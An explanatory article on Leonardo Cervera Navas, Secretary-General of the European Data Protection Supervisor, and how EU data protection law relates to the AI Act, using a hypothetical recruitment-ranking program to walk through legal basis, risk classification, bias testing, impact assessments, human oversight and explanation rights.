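# Leonardo Cervera Navas on data protection law as a foundation for AI governance

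## Who is Leonardo Cervera Navas, and which laws does he connect?

Leonardo Cervera Navas is Secretary-General of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the independent authority that supervises how the European Union's own institutions handle personal data. These institutions include the Commission, the Parliament and every smaller EU body, office and agency. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the EDPS also supervises their AI systems. Cervera Navas presents the EU's AI rules as a continuation of its data protection law, writing in the May 2026 blog post *Safe and Ethical AI* that the EU arrived at them by "building on the lessons learnt from the GDPR", its general law on personal data.

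### Career and office

Cervera Navas studied law at the University of Málaga and took a master's degree in European law at Granada. He joined the European Commission in 1999 and has worked on data protection in the EU institutions ever since, according to the EDPS's biography. When he started, the EU's main data protection law was a 1995 directive, and the GDPR was not adopted until 2016. He moved to the EDPS as a manager in 2010 and became its director in 2018. He is as much an administrator as a lawyer, with a diploma in human-resources management and experience as the EDPS's head of administration.

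In July 2023 he became the first Secretary-General of the EDPS, a newly created post. According to an EDPS press statement (2023), the job is to give strategic advice, oversee and coordinate the authority's activities, and support its head in external relations. The statement also announced a task force on AI that would report directly to him. He also sits on the management board, according to *Leonardo Cervera-Navas*, a profile by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The EDPS organisation chart (2025) places the units for enforcement, legislative advice, communication and staff under him.

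Wojciech Wiewiórowski, not Cervera Navas, heads the institution. "European Data Protection Supervisor" is the name of both the authority and the person who leads it, so it is easy to credit a remark to the wrong speaker. Wiewiórowski's five-year term began in December 2019 and ended on 5 December 2024. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, choose the Supervisor jointly and have not agreed on the next one. The Parliament's civil liberties committee put another candidate first, according to its announcement, *MEPs choose Bruno Gencarelli as top candidate for EU data protection watchdog*. Six months after the term ended, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that a decision was no closer. Kelber (2026), a former German data protection commissioner, complained in October 2026 that Wiewiórowski had spent two years as a caretaker, and said that such delays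 damage authorities that are meant to be independent. The Commission told reporters that Wiewiórowski will stay until a successor arrives, according to Euronews' *Selection process for EU privacy chief triggers complaints to ombudsman*.

As Secretary-General, Cervera Navas coordinates the EDPS's work and advises the person who leads it. His posts appear on the authority's own website and are good evidence of how its senior staff think, but they have no legal force and are not formal opinions like those the EDPS gives on draft laws. His wording usually shows whether a position is his own or the EDPS's. In *It's hatched*, a post on the EDPS's plan for AI, he wrote "in my opinion" when he proposed a network of AI contacts across the institutions, and "my view is" when he warned against treating every system as high-risk. For the handling of complaints, he switched to "The EDPS plans".

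### The three laws

Personal data are any information about an identifiable person, such as a name, a medical file or a voice recording. Two EU laws govern their use, and they differ mainly in whom they bind. The GDPR (General Data Protection Regulation) covers companies and national public bodies. Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 (EUDPR) covers the EU institutions and also sets out the duties of the EDPS. The AI Act regulates AI systems, whether or not they handle personal data.

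| Law | Whom it binds | What triggers it | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679 | Companies and national public bodies | The use of personal data | People's right to data protection, and their other rights where data use affects them |
| EUDPR, Regulation (EU) 2018/1725 | The EU institutions | The use of personal data | The same |
| AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | Those who develop or use AI systems, the EU institutions included | An AI system on the market or in use | Health, safety and fundamental rights |

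The core principles of data protection law apply to any technology. In *¿Puede la inteligencia artificial representar una amenaza para las instituciones*, a paper he gave in Madrid, Cervera (2023) explained what they mean for AI. A system must process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. People must be told how their data are used, whether as input to a finished model or to train or test one. He singled out data protection "by design and by default", the duty to build in safeguards from the start and make the protective setting the standard one.

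The organisation in charge must also be able to show that it complies, a duty lawyers call accountability. Before starting a risky use of data, it must write a data protection impact assessment, an analysis of the dangers to people and the measures to reduce them. If the risk is still high after those measures, it must consult the supervisory authority before going ahead, as the EDPS's blog explains.

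Whether information counts as personal data can depend on who holds it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in a case between the EDPS and the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency for failing banks. Zerdick (2026), summarizing the judgment in *Data Protection Day 2026*, described identifiability as "contextual, relational and functional". For instance, a list of patients under code numbers is personal data for the hospital that keeps the key, but it may not be for a research firm that has no way to find out the names.

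The AI Act applies to "AI systems", a category the GDPR does not contain. *Article 3*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Under Article 1, as reproduced in EdLaw's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the law aims both to improve the EU's internal market and encourage the uptake of trustworthy AI, and to secure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

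Data protection law and the AI Act overlap only in part. A spreadsheet of staff sick days falls under data protection law but not the AI Act. A program that learns to predict when a wind turbine's bearings will wear out is an AI system, but it need not use personal data. A program that reads CVs and ranks the applicants falls under both. The AI Act leaves the GDPR and the EUDPR intact, as the EDPS (2026) told a European Parliament working group in March 2026, so whoever runs such a program must comply with both sets of rules.

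### The AI Act's risk tiers

How strict the AI Act is depends on what a system could do to people. Risk, in Article 3, means the probability of harm combined with its severity. The summary at the head of *AI Act* (2024), a consolidated text of the law, divides AI systems into four tiers:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans these systems. Social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and treats them accordingly, is the usual example.
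- High risk: these systems are legal, but only under strict duties. A program that ranks job applicants belongs here.
- Limited risk: people must know that they are dealing with AI. A chatbot is the typical case.
- Minimal risk: the Act leaves these systems more or less alone. Spam filters are an example.

Most of the AI Act deals with the high-risk tier, and most of the duties fall on developers. In his Europe Day post, Cervera Navas described those duties as binding requirements on safety, transparency, human oversight and the protection of fundamental rights. His description of the tiers is less precise than the law. He left out limited risk and placed minimal-risk systems "outside the scope of the regulation". A minimal-risk system such as a spam filter that learns from examples still meets the definition of an AI system, but the Act imposes very few duties on the people who make or use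 it.

General-purpose AI models, which can power chatbots and many other products, have their own rules alongside the tiers. The outline of the Act by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, lists separate annexes on the technical documentation that providers of these models must draw up and on the criteria for models that pose a "systemic risk".

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, kept the tiers, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in its notice *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*. It delayed many of the high-risk duties until 2027 or 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Since 2 December 2026, the list of bans has also included systems that create or manipulate intimate material without consent, as the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados noted.

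### Provider, deployer and controller

The two kinds of law also use different names for those responsible. Suppose a software company develops a program that ranks job applicants and sells it under its own brand, and an EU agency buys the program to fill a vacancy. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider because it developed the system and put its name on it, and the agency is the deployer because it uses the system. Under data protection law, the controller is whoever decides why and how personal data are used. Here that is the agency, since it wants to hire somebody and chose to run the applications through the program. Because the agency belongs to the EU, the EUDPR applies.

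If the buyer were a private bank instead, the AI Act roles would stay the same, but the bank would answer for its applicants' data under the GDPR. If the company trained its program on thousands of old CVs, it decided for itself to use them that way, so it is the controller for that training, whoever buys the product later. If the agency has the program built to order and puts its own name on it, the agency becomes a provider as well, so one organisation can hold all three roles at once.

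The EDPS is examining a similar case in a pilot "regulatory sandbox" it launched in 2026. A sandbox is a controlled setting in which developers can build and test an AI system under a regulator's supervision. The EDPS chose a job-matching application that the European Commission developed. Cervera Navas expects it to have a "wide and significant impact" on candidates for posts in the EU administration. If the Commission puts the application into service under its own name and uses it to select staff, it will be both the provider and the deployer of the system, as well as the controller of the candidates' data.

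### His statements on AI

Cervera Navas has not written a book or a long legal study on AI. His case has to be put together from short texts for mixed audiences:

- 4 October 2023, a paper in Spanish. Cervera presented it at the Fundación Rafael del Pino in Madrid, before guests who included a former president of Spain's Constitutional Court. It is his fullest text on AI, and its subject is the danger to democratic institutions. The AI Act was still a draft at the time, so his remarks about it concern a proposal.
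- Mid-2024, a blog post on the EDPS's plan for AI. He wrote it shortly before the AI Act entered into force, and built it around a meeting with the secretaries-general of other EU institutions that he had called for 14 May 2024.
- Winter 2024–25, a blog post on the first meeting of the AI correspondents. These are contacts for AI Act matters whom the institutions name voluntarily, as his post in the EDPS's blog index explains.
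- 28 January 2025, a speech. The EDPS lists it as Cervera Navas (2025), in *CPDP*, his opening remarks at the Data Protection Day conference in Brussels. The account of what he said comes from the digital-policy project CADE, which reported that he spoke about foreign algorithms and European democracy.
- July 2025, a blog post on a meeting of data protection officers, the staff who advise each institution on data protection and independently monitor its compliance.
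- May 2026, the Europe Day post, in which he draws the line from data protection to the AI Act most directly.
- June and November 2026, two more blog posts on the officers' meetings. The second, on a gathering in Amsterdam, appears in the copy of the EDPS's news feed kept by Europrivacy (2026).

Much of the content in the posts on meetings comes from people other than Cervera Navas. In his June 2026 post, *Shaping data protection priorities*, he mostly reported what his colleagues had told the officers. Wiewiórowski warned against reforms that weaken fundamental rights, and Luis Velasco, who heads the technology unit, told them about updated guidance on AI risks. Wiewiórowski also wrote the blog post on the correspondents' second meeting, in October 2025.

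In an older post on explainable AI, listed in another of the EDPS's blog indexes, Cervera Navas called it essential to understand how AI works when recruiters and healthcare providers rely on it for decisions about people. Many of his talks are on record only by title. The day after the Madrid paper, he spoke at the regional parliament of Castile and León on the challenges of AI for data protection, according to the programme from APDCAT (2023), the Catalan data protection authority. The IAPP's profile lists conference sessions, among them "The Alignment Problem in AI Viewed Through the Lens of European Law", and calls him a "speaker" at each, which could mean panellist or moderator. Panels he moderated show which questions he thought worth asking, but not his own positions.

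Remarks made in January 2026 under the title "Acting Secretary-General" are Thomas Zerdick's, not Cervera Navas's. Zerdick, who heads the EDPS's supervision and enforcement unit, gave the closing speech at Data Protection Day on 28 January 2026 under that title.

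## Why does he start from fundamental rights and data protection?

In EU law, the protection of personal data is a separate fundamental right. The Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, begins with human dignity and has one article on private life and another on personal data. The second of these, Article 8, requires organisations to use personal data fairly, for specified purposes and on a legal basis, and requires an independent authority to check that they do. So when Cervera Navas starts from data protection, he is already talking about fundamental rights and the kind of authority he works for. He made the case most fully in the Madrid paper of October 2023, which he signed as Leonardo Cervera.

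### From personal data to elections

The paper begins with what AI needs, computing power and data, which Cervera compared to the tinder and the spark that lit a new fire. Companies and public bodies had been recording daily life for years, from emails and online purchases to data from activity wristbands, and the pandemic sped this up. In 2023 he worried less about the demand for more data than about its reuse for purposes far from the original one. For instance, a runner might let an app record her heart rate, and an insurer might later use the same records to train a program that sets premiums. The rule against this, called purpose limitation, requires an organisation to state what it wants the data for and keep to compatible uses.

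He argued that personalised medicine and social care depend on personal data, so he did not conclude that AI should do without it. In his view, the harm comes from processing data badly. An organisation may fail to secure the data and expose people to needless risks, or it may use the data unfairly, against their interests. Data protection law suits this view because it regulates the use of data without forbidding it.

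He then turned to politics. Marketing firms have long practised profiling, which means using what they know about a customer to infer what they don't. An algorithm can predict somebody's religion or political opinions from their taste in music or books. A campaign can use such predictions to send each voter the message most likely to sway them, a practice known as micro-targeting. Cervera warned that these messages may manipulate some people's votes and discourage others from taking part. Public debate also suffers, because people can't answer claims they haven't seen. His example was Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy that used the data of tens of millions of Facebook users to profile voters.

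The mechanism is plausible, but his evidence for its effects is thin. He wrote that several international reports prove that democracy is in retreat, in Spain as elsewhere, because of the improper use of AI. His footnote cites a 2021 report on AI and privacy by the UN's human rights office and a 2023 study in which Stanford researchers found some AI-written political messages at least as persuasive as messages written by people. As he describes them, neither measured a decline in democracy or traced one to AI. The Stanford result isn't about profiling either, because it compares AI writers with human ones regardless of what they know about the reader. His passage on "cancel culture", which he likened to Nazi and Stalinist smear campaigns, is even less relevant, since people can ostracise each other online without AI.

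Cervera Navas had blamed the misuse of data more sweepingly in *Marching together as Europeans*, a post for Data Protection Day, apparently from January 2023. He wrote that foreign powers had turned social media against European democracies and that algorithms had lured children into dangerous online challenges, "all of this, of course, by illegally processing the personal data of our citizens". That goes too far, because a network of automated accounts can spread a false story without holding a profile of anyone.

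Cervera was more careful on this point in the Madrid paper. He discussed automated accounts and faked videos, and admitted that Europe lacked the legal and policing tools to counter such malicious uses. He proposed labelling AI-made content and using programs to detect fakes, for example by looking for unnatural blinking or a missing heartbeat, but neither remedy comes from data protection law.

Cervera Navas mentioned foreign interference only briefly in Madrid. CADE reported that his January 2025 speech raised the theme of foreign algorithms, which puts more weight on who controls the technology, a question that data protection law only partly resolves.

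### Do rights slow AI down?

Cervera warned his Madrid audience against the "siren songs" of interested parties who claim that society must sacrifice privacy to get the benefits of AI. He called this an old "false dichotomy". He added that Europeans already had one important safeguard, because any AI system that processes personal data must comply with the GDPR.

He was right about the safeguard. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees many of the big American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland, was supervising AI before the AI Act came into force. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers this work from 2021 to 2025. The report's observations fall under familiar data protection headings, such as transparency, legal basis, the right to object and automated decisions.

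Critics of the GDPR can point to the same kind of supervision as evidence of the law's drawbacks. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the country went without ChatGPT for about a month. In June 2024 Meta put off the European launch of its AI assistant after the Irish authority asked it to delay training on users' posts, and the assistant didn't launch there until the following spring. Critics also see a conflict between the law and the way developers build large models. Developers want to gather as much text as possible and find uses for the model later, but the GDPR requires them to state a purpose and use only the data needed for it. A large company can pay lawyers to resolve this conflict, while a start-up may build something else or move.

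These cases prove that the two products were delayed, but both were American, so the delays do not explain why Europe has so few leading AI companies. Another possible explanation is a shortage of hardware. Alex Petropoulos, a co-author of the scenario *Europe 2031*, told WIRED Greece that Europe has 5% of the world's AI computing power and America has 80% (*Άλεξ Πετρόπουλος*, 2026). A gap that size would hold developers back under any privacy law. The GDPR may still have contributed to it, because strict rules may be one reason investors build elsewhere.

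Cervera Navas offered no figures in reply. He argued in Madrid that AI can bring wealth, better health and free time without people giving up their rights, and that giving them up would itself damage democracy. His later posts seem closer to accepting that protection has drawbacks. In 2024 he warned of "paralysis" if institutions treat every system as high-risk. He noted that organisations generally spend about 10% of their IT resources on cybersecurity, and proposed similar estimates for the cost of managing AI risks. In 2026 he wrote that the EU institutions were trying to balance AI's efficiency against the protection of fundamental rights. If the two must be balanced, more of one can mean less of the other, so it is easier to argue that protecting rights justifies some loss of efficiency than to deny the conflict.

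The dispute has since reached the GDPR. According to Europrivacy's news feed, the EDPS and two German data protection authorities held a debate in June 2026, titled "From Omnibus to Opportunity", on the Commission's plans to simplify EU digital law and their implications for the GDPR.

### "Dignity by design"

Cervera ended the Madrid paper by arguing that, because data protection law requires data protection by design, people should be able to speak of "the dignity of persons by design" in AI. The proposal reflects what he called "digital humanism", the view that developers should build ethics into an application from the start.

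Data protection by design is a more precise idea than the same approach applied to dignity. A hospital that commissions a booking app can apply data protection by design by asking only for the details it needs, hiding them from staff who don't need them and deleting them on time. An inspector can check each of these, but Cervera did not say what an inspector would check for dignity. A care robot that stores no data could still humiliate an old man by talking to him as if he were a child, and data protection law would do little to help him. The proposal takes a method from data protection, building in safeguards before anyone gets hurt, and applies it to a wider value that the law protects less precisely.

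His demands for the AI Act, then still a draft, give some idea of what he meant. He wanted a ban on remote biometric identification in public places, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or the way they walk. The EDPS and the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, had already called for one. He also wanted a ban on systems that infer people's emotions. The Act as passed bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions, and it lets the police use live facial recognition in public for a short list of serious purposes.

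Philosophers may do more than lawyers to give the phrase meaning, and the EDPS has begun to work with some. In late 2026 it announced a collaboration with Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, titled "Contemporary challenges, ancient wisdom: philosophy meets AI policy", that pairs philosophical research with AI supervision. The announcement on the EDPS blog has no byline. The EDPS agenda lists Cervera Navas as a participant in a Brussels event of the same name but does not record any remarks. The collaboration is therefore evidence of the EDPS's interests, not of his own views.

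Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI hopes to do for AI what philosophers did for medical ethics forty years ago, according to its *About the Institute*. The *Lyceum Project*, an earlier white paper that the institute supported, proposes a qualified human right to a human decision. This right would keep AI out of some decisions and let people opt out of others or appeal. A proposal like this could make "dignity by design" concrete enough for engineers to build and inspectors to check.

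### The second "big idea"

In the Europe Day post of May 2026, Cervera Navas compared data protection to the 1950 agreement between France and Germany to put their coal and steel under a common authority instead of competing for them. The European Union grew out of that plan, and he described data protection as another "big idea" of this kind. Data protection took shape in the 1990s and 2000s, entered the Charter, and led to the creation of the EDPS in 2004 and the GDPR in 2016. The rules for AI came next and drew on lessons from the GDPR. In *EDPS frames safe AI as Europe's next big idea*, Digital Watch interpreted the post as an attempt to present AI governance as part of a "broader rights-based digital policy tradition".

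The post does not list any of the lessons. The AI Act came eight years after the GDPR, but this does not prove that the Act is based on the GDPR. Cervera Navas credited two other sources as well, a special committee of the European Parliament and the Commission's expert group, which wrote ethics guidelines for AI in 2019. The expert group set seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including privacy and data governance. Transparency and accountability would also be familiar to any data protection officer, but technical robustness and environmental well-being have other origins.

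He begins in the 1990s, but earlier laws might have supported his argument better. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970, and in 1981 the Council of Europe opened a treaty on the "automatic processing" of personal data. Lawmakers were already worried about how computers might be used to process people's files, so AI can be seen as a new form of the problem they invented data protection to address.

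According to an unsigned summary on the EDPS blog page, the AI Act and three other digital laws "each rely on the foundation provided by" the GDPR, which is a stronger claim than he made. It is correct in the sense that the AI Act assumes the GDPR will go on governing personal data. But most of the AI Act's design suggests that the legislators did not take it from the GDPR.

### A law built for products

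The EU regulates toys, lifts and machinery in a standard way. The manufacturer checks the product against safety requirements before selling it, a procedure called conformity assessment. For some products, an outside inspector called a notified body must do the checking. Once the product is on sale, a market surveillance authority can test it and order a recall. The AI Act applies this model to high-risk AI systems. The EDPS describes its general mission as protecting the fundamental rights to privacy and data protection, yet under the AI Act it is a "market surveillance authority" and a "notified body". It had welcomed both roles while the law was still a draft, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's note *European Data Protection Supervisor Releases New Opinion*.

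The same difference appears in the treaty articles on which the two laws are based. Every EU law must cite the article that gives the legislators their power. The GDPR is based on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers data protection, while the AI Act is based mainly on Article 114, which covers the internal market. In the AI Act, the legislators relied on Article 16 only for a few limits on how the police may use AI.

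The difference matters because a system can meet the standards of product law and still violate someone's rights. A product inspector checks whether a system is safe enough for the market, and some rate of error is acceptable. Suppose a program that ranks job applicants treats one in a hundred unfairly. It may pass its tests, but that applicant still has a right to fair treatment, however well the program treated the other ninety-nine. Data protection law lets her demand her data, object to their use or complain to an authority. The AI Act also gives individuals some remedies, but it consists mostly of duties on providers.

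In 2025 the EDPS itself "prioritised a strict 'functional separation'" between its new AI responsibilities and its data protection work, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). An authority might do this to avoid conflicts between its roles, for example, but it would have less need to if supervising AI were simply more data protection.

Cervera Navas's account still fits the aims of the AI Act, though it fits the Act's structure less well. The Act names fundamental rights among the things it protects, and legislators can use product safety rules to protect them. He made that link himself in Madrid when he compared AI supervision to aviation safety.

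### Harm without personal data

Data protection law does not address the danger from an AI system that damages a power grid or helps a chemist make a poison. It may still apply to the model, because developers train large models on text that is full of names and biographies.

Dangers like these have moved up the Commission's agenda. On 16 November 2026 its science and ethics advisory groups published a joint statement, listed on the ethics group's site as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), they argued that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. They recommended strong rules, a pace of development that matches the danger, independent capacity to evaluate models, a system for safety and continuous learning, and stronger safeguards for systems that are highly autonomous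 or hard to reverse. They also called for the protection of human agency, which is close to Cervera's "digital humanism". But their recommendations start from what a system can do, whereas Cervera starts from the data it uses.

### Will the world follow?

In 2023 Cervera Navas hoped that Europe could export its AI rules as it had exported the GDPR. He was referring to the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the way EU rules spread. Companies that want to sell in Europe often find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere, and other governments then copy the law. A year later he wrote that "the world is watching us again as a role model".

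The effect is weaker when a company can easily treat Europe separately. Meta did this when it launched its assistant elsewhere but held it back in the EU. The EU has also postponed many of its duties for high-risk AI systems, so other governments have had little chance to see how they work.

The language of rights has gained wider acceptance abroad. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI and human rights without a vote, as Yuval Shany reported in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. The Council's resolutions do not bind states, so a government can support this one without adopting anything like the EU's risk tiers or setting up an independent authority to enforce them.

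## How do data protection law and the AI Act fit together?

Under Article 2(7), the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR or the EUDPR, so both sets of duties apply, and complying with one is no defence for breaking the other. The July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept that rule, with two exceptions. Article 4a lets organisations use sensitive data to test AI systems for bias, and Article 59 lets developers reuse personal data in a regulatory sandbox for certain public-interest projects.

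In May 2025 Cervera Navas moderated a panel on this subject, organised by the EDPS at the CPDP conference in Brussels. The programme, *Navigating the Interface Between the AI Act and GDPR*, listed three questions: how experience with the GDPR will help implement the AI Act, how far the Act serves the GDPR's goals, and how businesses are complying with both. The speakers included an adviser to Hamburg's data protection authority, the head of Spain's AI supervisory agency and the founder of an Italian AI company.

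The EDPS's sandbox pilot covers the European Commission's job-matching application, which is a good test case for the first two questions. Cervera Navas has not said how the application works, so the following example, including every detail of the program, is hypothetical. Suppose it reads CVs, compares them with a vacancy and gives recruiters a ranked list. The recruiters interview the top 50 of 900 applicants, and a translator named Marta ranks 212th.

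### Legal basis and purpose

The Commission needs a legal basis in data protection law before it can use any CVs. Article 5 of the EUDPR allows an institution to use personal data that it needs for a public task under EU law, such as recruiting officials. The AI Act contains no general permission of this kind, so a developer could meet all of the Act's technical requirements and still have had no right to use the CVs on which it trained the system.

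Marta sent her CV to apply for a post, so comparing it with the vacancy fits that purpose. Using it to train the next version of the program is a different purpose. The Commission would have to show that it is compatible with the original one or find a separate basis for it.

Article 59 of the AI Act could help, because it lets developers in a sandbox reuse personal data they already hold to build systems that improve public administration. They may do this only if anonymous or synthetic data would be inadequate, they delete the personal data afterwards, and the tests don't lead to decisions about the people concerned. The Commission could therefore test the program on Marta's old application, but it couldn't reject her because of the result. Cervera Navas has not said whether the pilot uses Article 59.

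### Is the application high-risk?

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes recruitment, but whether a job-matching tool counts as high-risk depends on who uses it. According to *Employment*, a European Commission page of worked examples, a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters is high-risk even if they can override the ranking, while a tool that only candidates use, to find suitable vacancies, is not.

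"Job-matching application" could describe either kind. Cervera Navas expects it to have a "wide and significant impact", which suggests, but does not prove, that it is a tool for recruiters. If the application only recommended vacancies to Marta, the high-risk duties would not apply, but the EUDPR would still protect her CV.

The Act also exempts some recruitment tools that perform narrow tasks, such as scheduling interviews or organising CVs in a searchable database. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *High-risk AI systems*. A program that scores Marta's suitability from her career history is profiling her, so it cannot be exempt.

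The Commission has an unusual role here because it both develops the application and interprets the categories. In May 2026 it published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* to help providers, deployers and authorities decide which systems are high-risk.

Even if the program is high-risk, the AI Act's main duties for recruitment systems start only on 2 December 2027. The Commission may have until August 2030 to comply if it puts the program into service before then and does not change its design significantly. The amended Article 111 sets that later deadline for systems meant for public authorities, which presumably include EU institutions. The EUDPR applies as soon as the program processes the first CV. This timing supports Cervera Navas's view of data protection as a foundation, because for several years the EUDPR may be the only one of the two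 laws with detailed duties for the program.

Cervera Navas mistakenly placed minimal-risk systems outside the AI Act, but correcting this helps his case. The Act imposes few duties on these systems, so when they use personal data, most of the protection comes from data protection law. One of those few duties is in Article 4, which requires providers and deployers of any AI system to support AI literacy among their staff. Article 4 covers the spam filter on a recruiter's mailbox, for example, and data protection law also applies because the filter reads applicants' emails.

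### Data quality and bias

The EUDPR and the AI Act set different standards for data. The EUDPR requires personal data to be accurate and limited to what is necessary for its purpose. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to use relevant and sufficiently representative data and to check it for biases. A thousand CVs may all be accurate, but if 900 of them come from men, a program trained on them may learn to underrate women. Article 10 addresses that problem more directly than the EUDPR's accuracy rule does.

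The two laws can also conflict. To find out whether the program marks down disabled candidates, the Commission has to know who is disabled. Data protection law generally forbids the use of data on health, ethnic origin, religion and other "special categories". Article 4a of the AI Act makes an exception for bias testing where using such data is "strictly necessary". The provider must show that other data would not work. It must also restrict access to the data, keep them from third parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Sex and age are not special categories, so the Commission can test for bias against women or older candidates under the ordinary rules.

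The exception used to cover only providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus extended it to deployers and to other AI systems, so an agency that buys a ranking program can now test it for bias too. In a joint opinion on the proposal, the EDPB and EDPS supported the general aim of making the AI Act easier to implement. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they were also concerned about how some changes would affect fundamental rights, and it discusses the use of sensitive data first. A list of disabled applicants can help protect them from a biased program, but a leak could reveal their disabilities.

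The new article permits deployers to test for bias but doesn't oblige them to. The permission is already in force, but providers' duty to look for bias in high-risk recruitment systems doesn't start until December 2027. The Commission is therefore already allowed to test its application for bias against disabled people, but Article 10 does not yet require it to.

### Two impact assessments

Data protection law and the AI Act overlap most in the paperwork they require. Article 27 of the AI Act, reproduced in *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires public bodies and certain other deployers to write an assessment in addition to the one for data protection.

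| | Data protection impact assessment (EUDPR, Article 39) | Fundamental rights impact assessment (AI Act, Article 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Data processing that is likely to create a high risk | First use of a high-risk AI system, with some exceptions |
| Contents | The processing and its purpose, its necessity and proportionality, the risks and the safeguards | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may harm and how, human oversight, and plans for harm and complaints |
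| Next step | Consult the EDPS if the risk remains high | Notify the market surveillance authority of the results |

The two documents share much of their content. Both should cover the risk that the program will discriminate against disabled candidates, because a data protection assessment covers all of people's rights and freedoms, not just privacy. But only the EUDPR requires the Commission to justify the processing as necessary. If recruiters could read 900 applications in a week, the Commission may struggle to justify profiling every applicant. The AI Act requires a plan for responding to harm, including a way to complain.

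The Digital Omnibus tried to reduce the duplication. The original text, which the European Commission's *Article 27* still shows, said only that the rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection one. The amended Article 27(4) lets a deployer refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or copy them in.

However, Article 27(4) refers only to assessments under the GDPR and the directive on police data, not the EUDPR. Read literally, it lets a city council use the shortcut but not the Commission. The omission looks like an oversight, because the same amending law refers to the EUDPR in Articles 2(7) and 4a. The European Commission's *Article 26* has the same gap where it requires deployers to use the provider's information for their data protection assessments.

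In practice the gap may matter little. Article 27 does not stop an institution from copying text from its earlier assessment, and the EUDPR's assessment closely follows the GDPR's. But an institution that only refers to its earlier assessment has no express rule to rely on if the supervisor objects. Answering each of the AI Act's questions in full would be safer, but that is the duplication the amendment was meant to prevent.

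A more serious criticism than the extra paperwork is that the laws can conflict. Fazlioglu (2026) found "tension and inconsistency" between them as well as overlap in *EU AI Act*, an analysis last updated in October 2026. The two assessments can lead to different conclusions about the same program. A team working on data protection may want to delete information about disability while the team testing for bias wants to keep it, and even a perfect cross-reference wouldn't settle that disagreement.

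Others think the rights assessment requires too little. The Spanish consumer federation CECU criticised the assessment's limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards" in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025). For instance, most private employers do not have to write one when they use AI in hiring. But the GDPR still requires them to do a data protection assessment if the AI creates a high risk for applicants.

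The EDPS is already working on part of the solution. Cervera Navas reported in June 2026 that data protection officers had used a case study to test a common template for assessments under the EUDPR, with questions on necessity, proportionality and risk. EDPS staff had adapted the template from one by the EDPB. The AI Office, the Commission's AI enforcement arm, must produce a separate questionnaire for the rights assessment. If the EDPS designed its template so that the answers fitted that questionnaire, the institutions could avoid much of the duplication despite the gap in Article 27(4). Cervera Navas did not mention this possibility.

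### Human oversight

Article 24 of the EUDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions, for example where EU law authorises the decision. If the program itself rejected everyone below 50th place, Marta could rely on this right. If a recruiter looked at the list and then sent the rejections, the Commission could reply that a human had decided.

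The Court of Justice limited that defence in 2023, in a GDPR case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. The same reasoning might apply to a ranking that recruiters almost always follow.

The AI Act applies even if a person actually makes the decision. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties fill a gap in data protection law, whose rule on automated decisions gives Marta little protection once a recruiter plays a meaningful part in the decision.

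Effective human oversight requires more than the authority to override a program. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories. Advisers could change the result but often couldn't do so effectively because they had too much work, too little training and unclear guidelines. The EDPS used the case in a report on human oversight, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. A recruiter with 900 applications and one afternoon would have much the same problem. The AI Act requires "necessary support", which could be read to include enough time, but it sets no minimum. The EDPS has also published a checklist on human intervention, which Cervera Navas mentioned in his June report.

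### What can a rejected candidate find out?

Marta may not know that a program ranked her. The AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk recruitment system to tell her, and the EUDPR requires the Commission to explain how it uses her data. Even then, the recruiters may not know why the program ranked her 212th.

Cervera Navas took up this problem in the EDPS's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence needs Human Intelligence*. He described many modern AI models as "black boxes" that reach conclusions without much explanation. He asked whether explainable AI, techniques for showing how a model arrives at its results, could solve this, and what its risks might be.

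Such a technique might show that a two-year gap in Marta's CV lowered her score, but a person has to judge whether the gap should count against her, especially if she spent those years caring for a child.

Marta's legal right to an explanation depends on whether the program made the decision alone. If it did, the EUDPR entitles her to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that the matching right in the GDPR requires an intelligible account of how the system used a person's data, and that a complex formula is not enough. Under the EUDPR, Marta could usually also contest the decision and ask for a human to review it.

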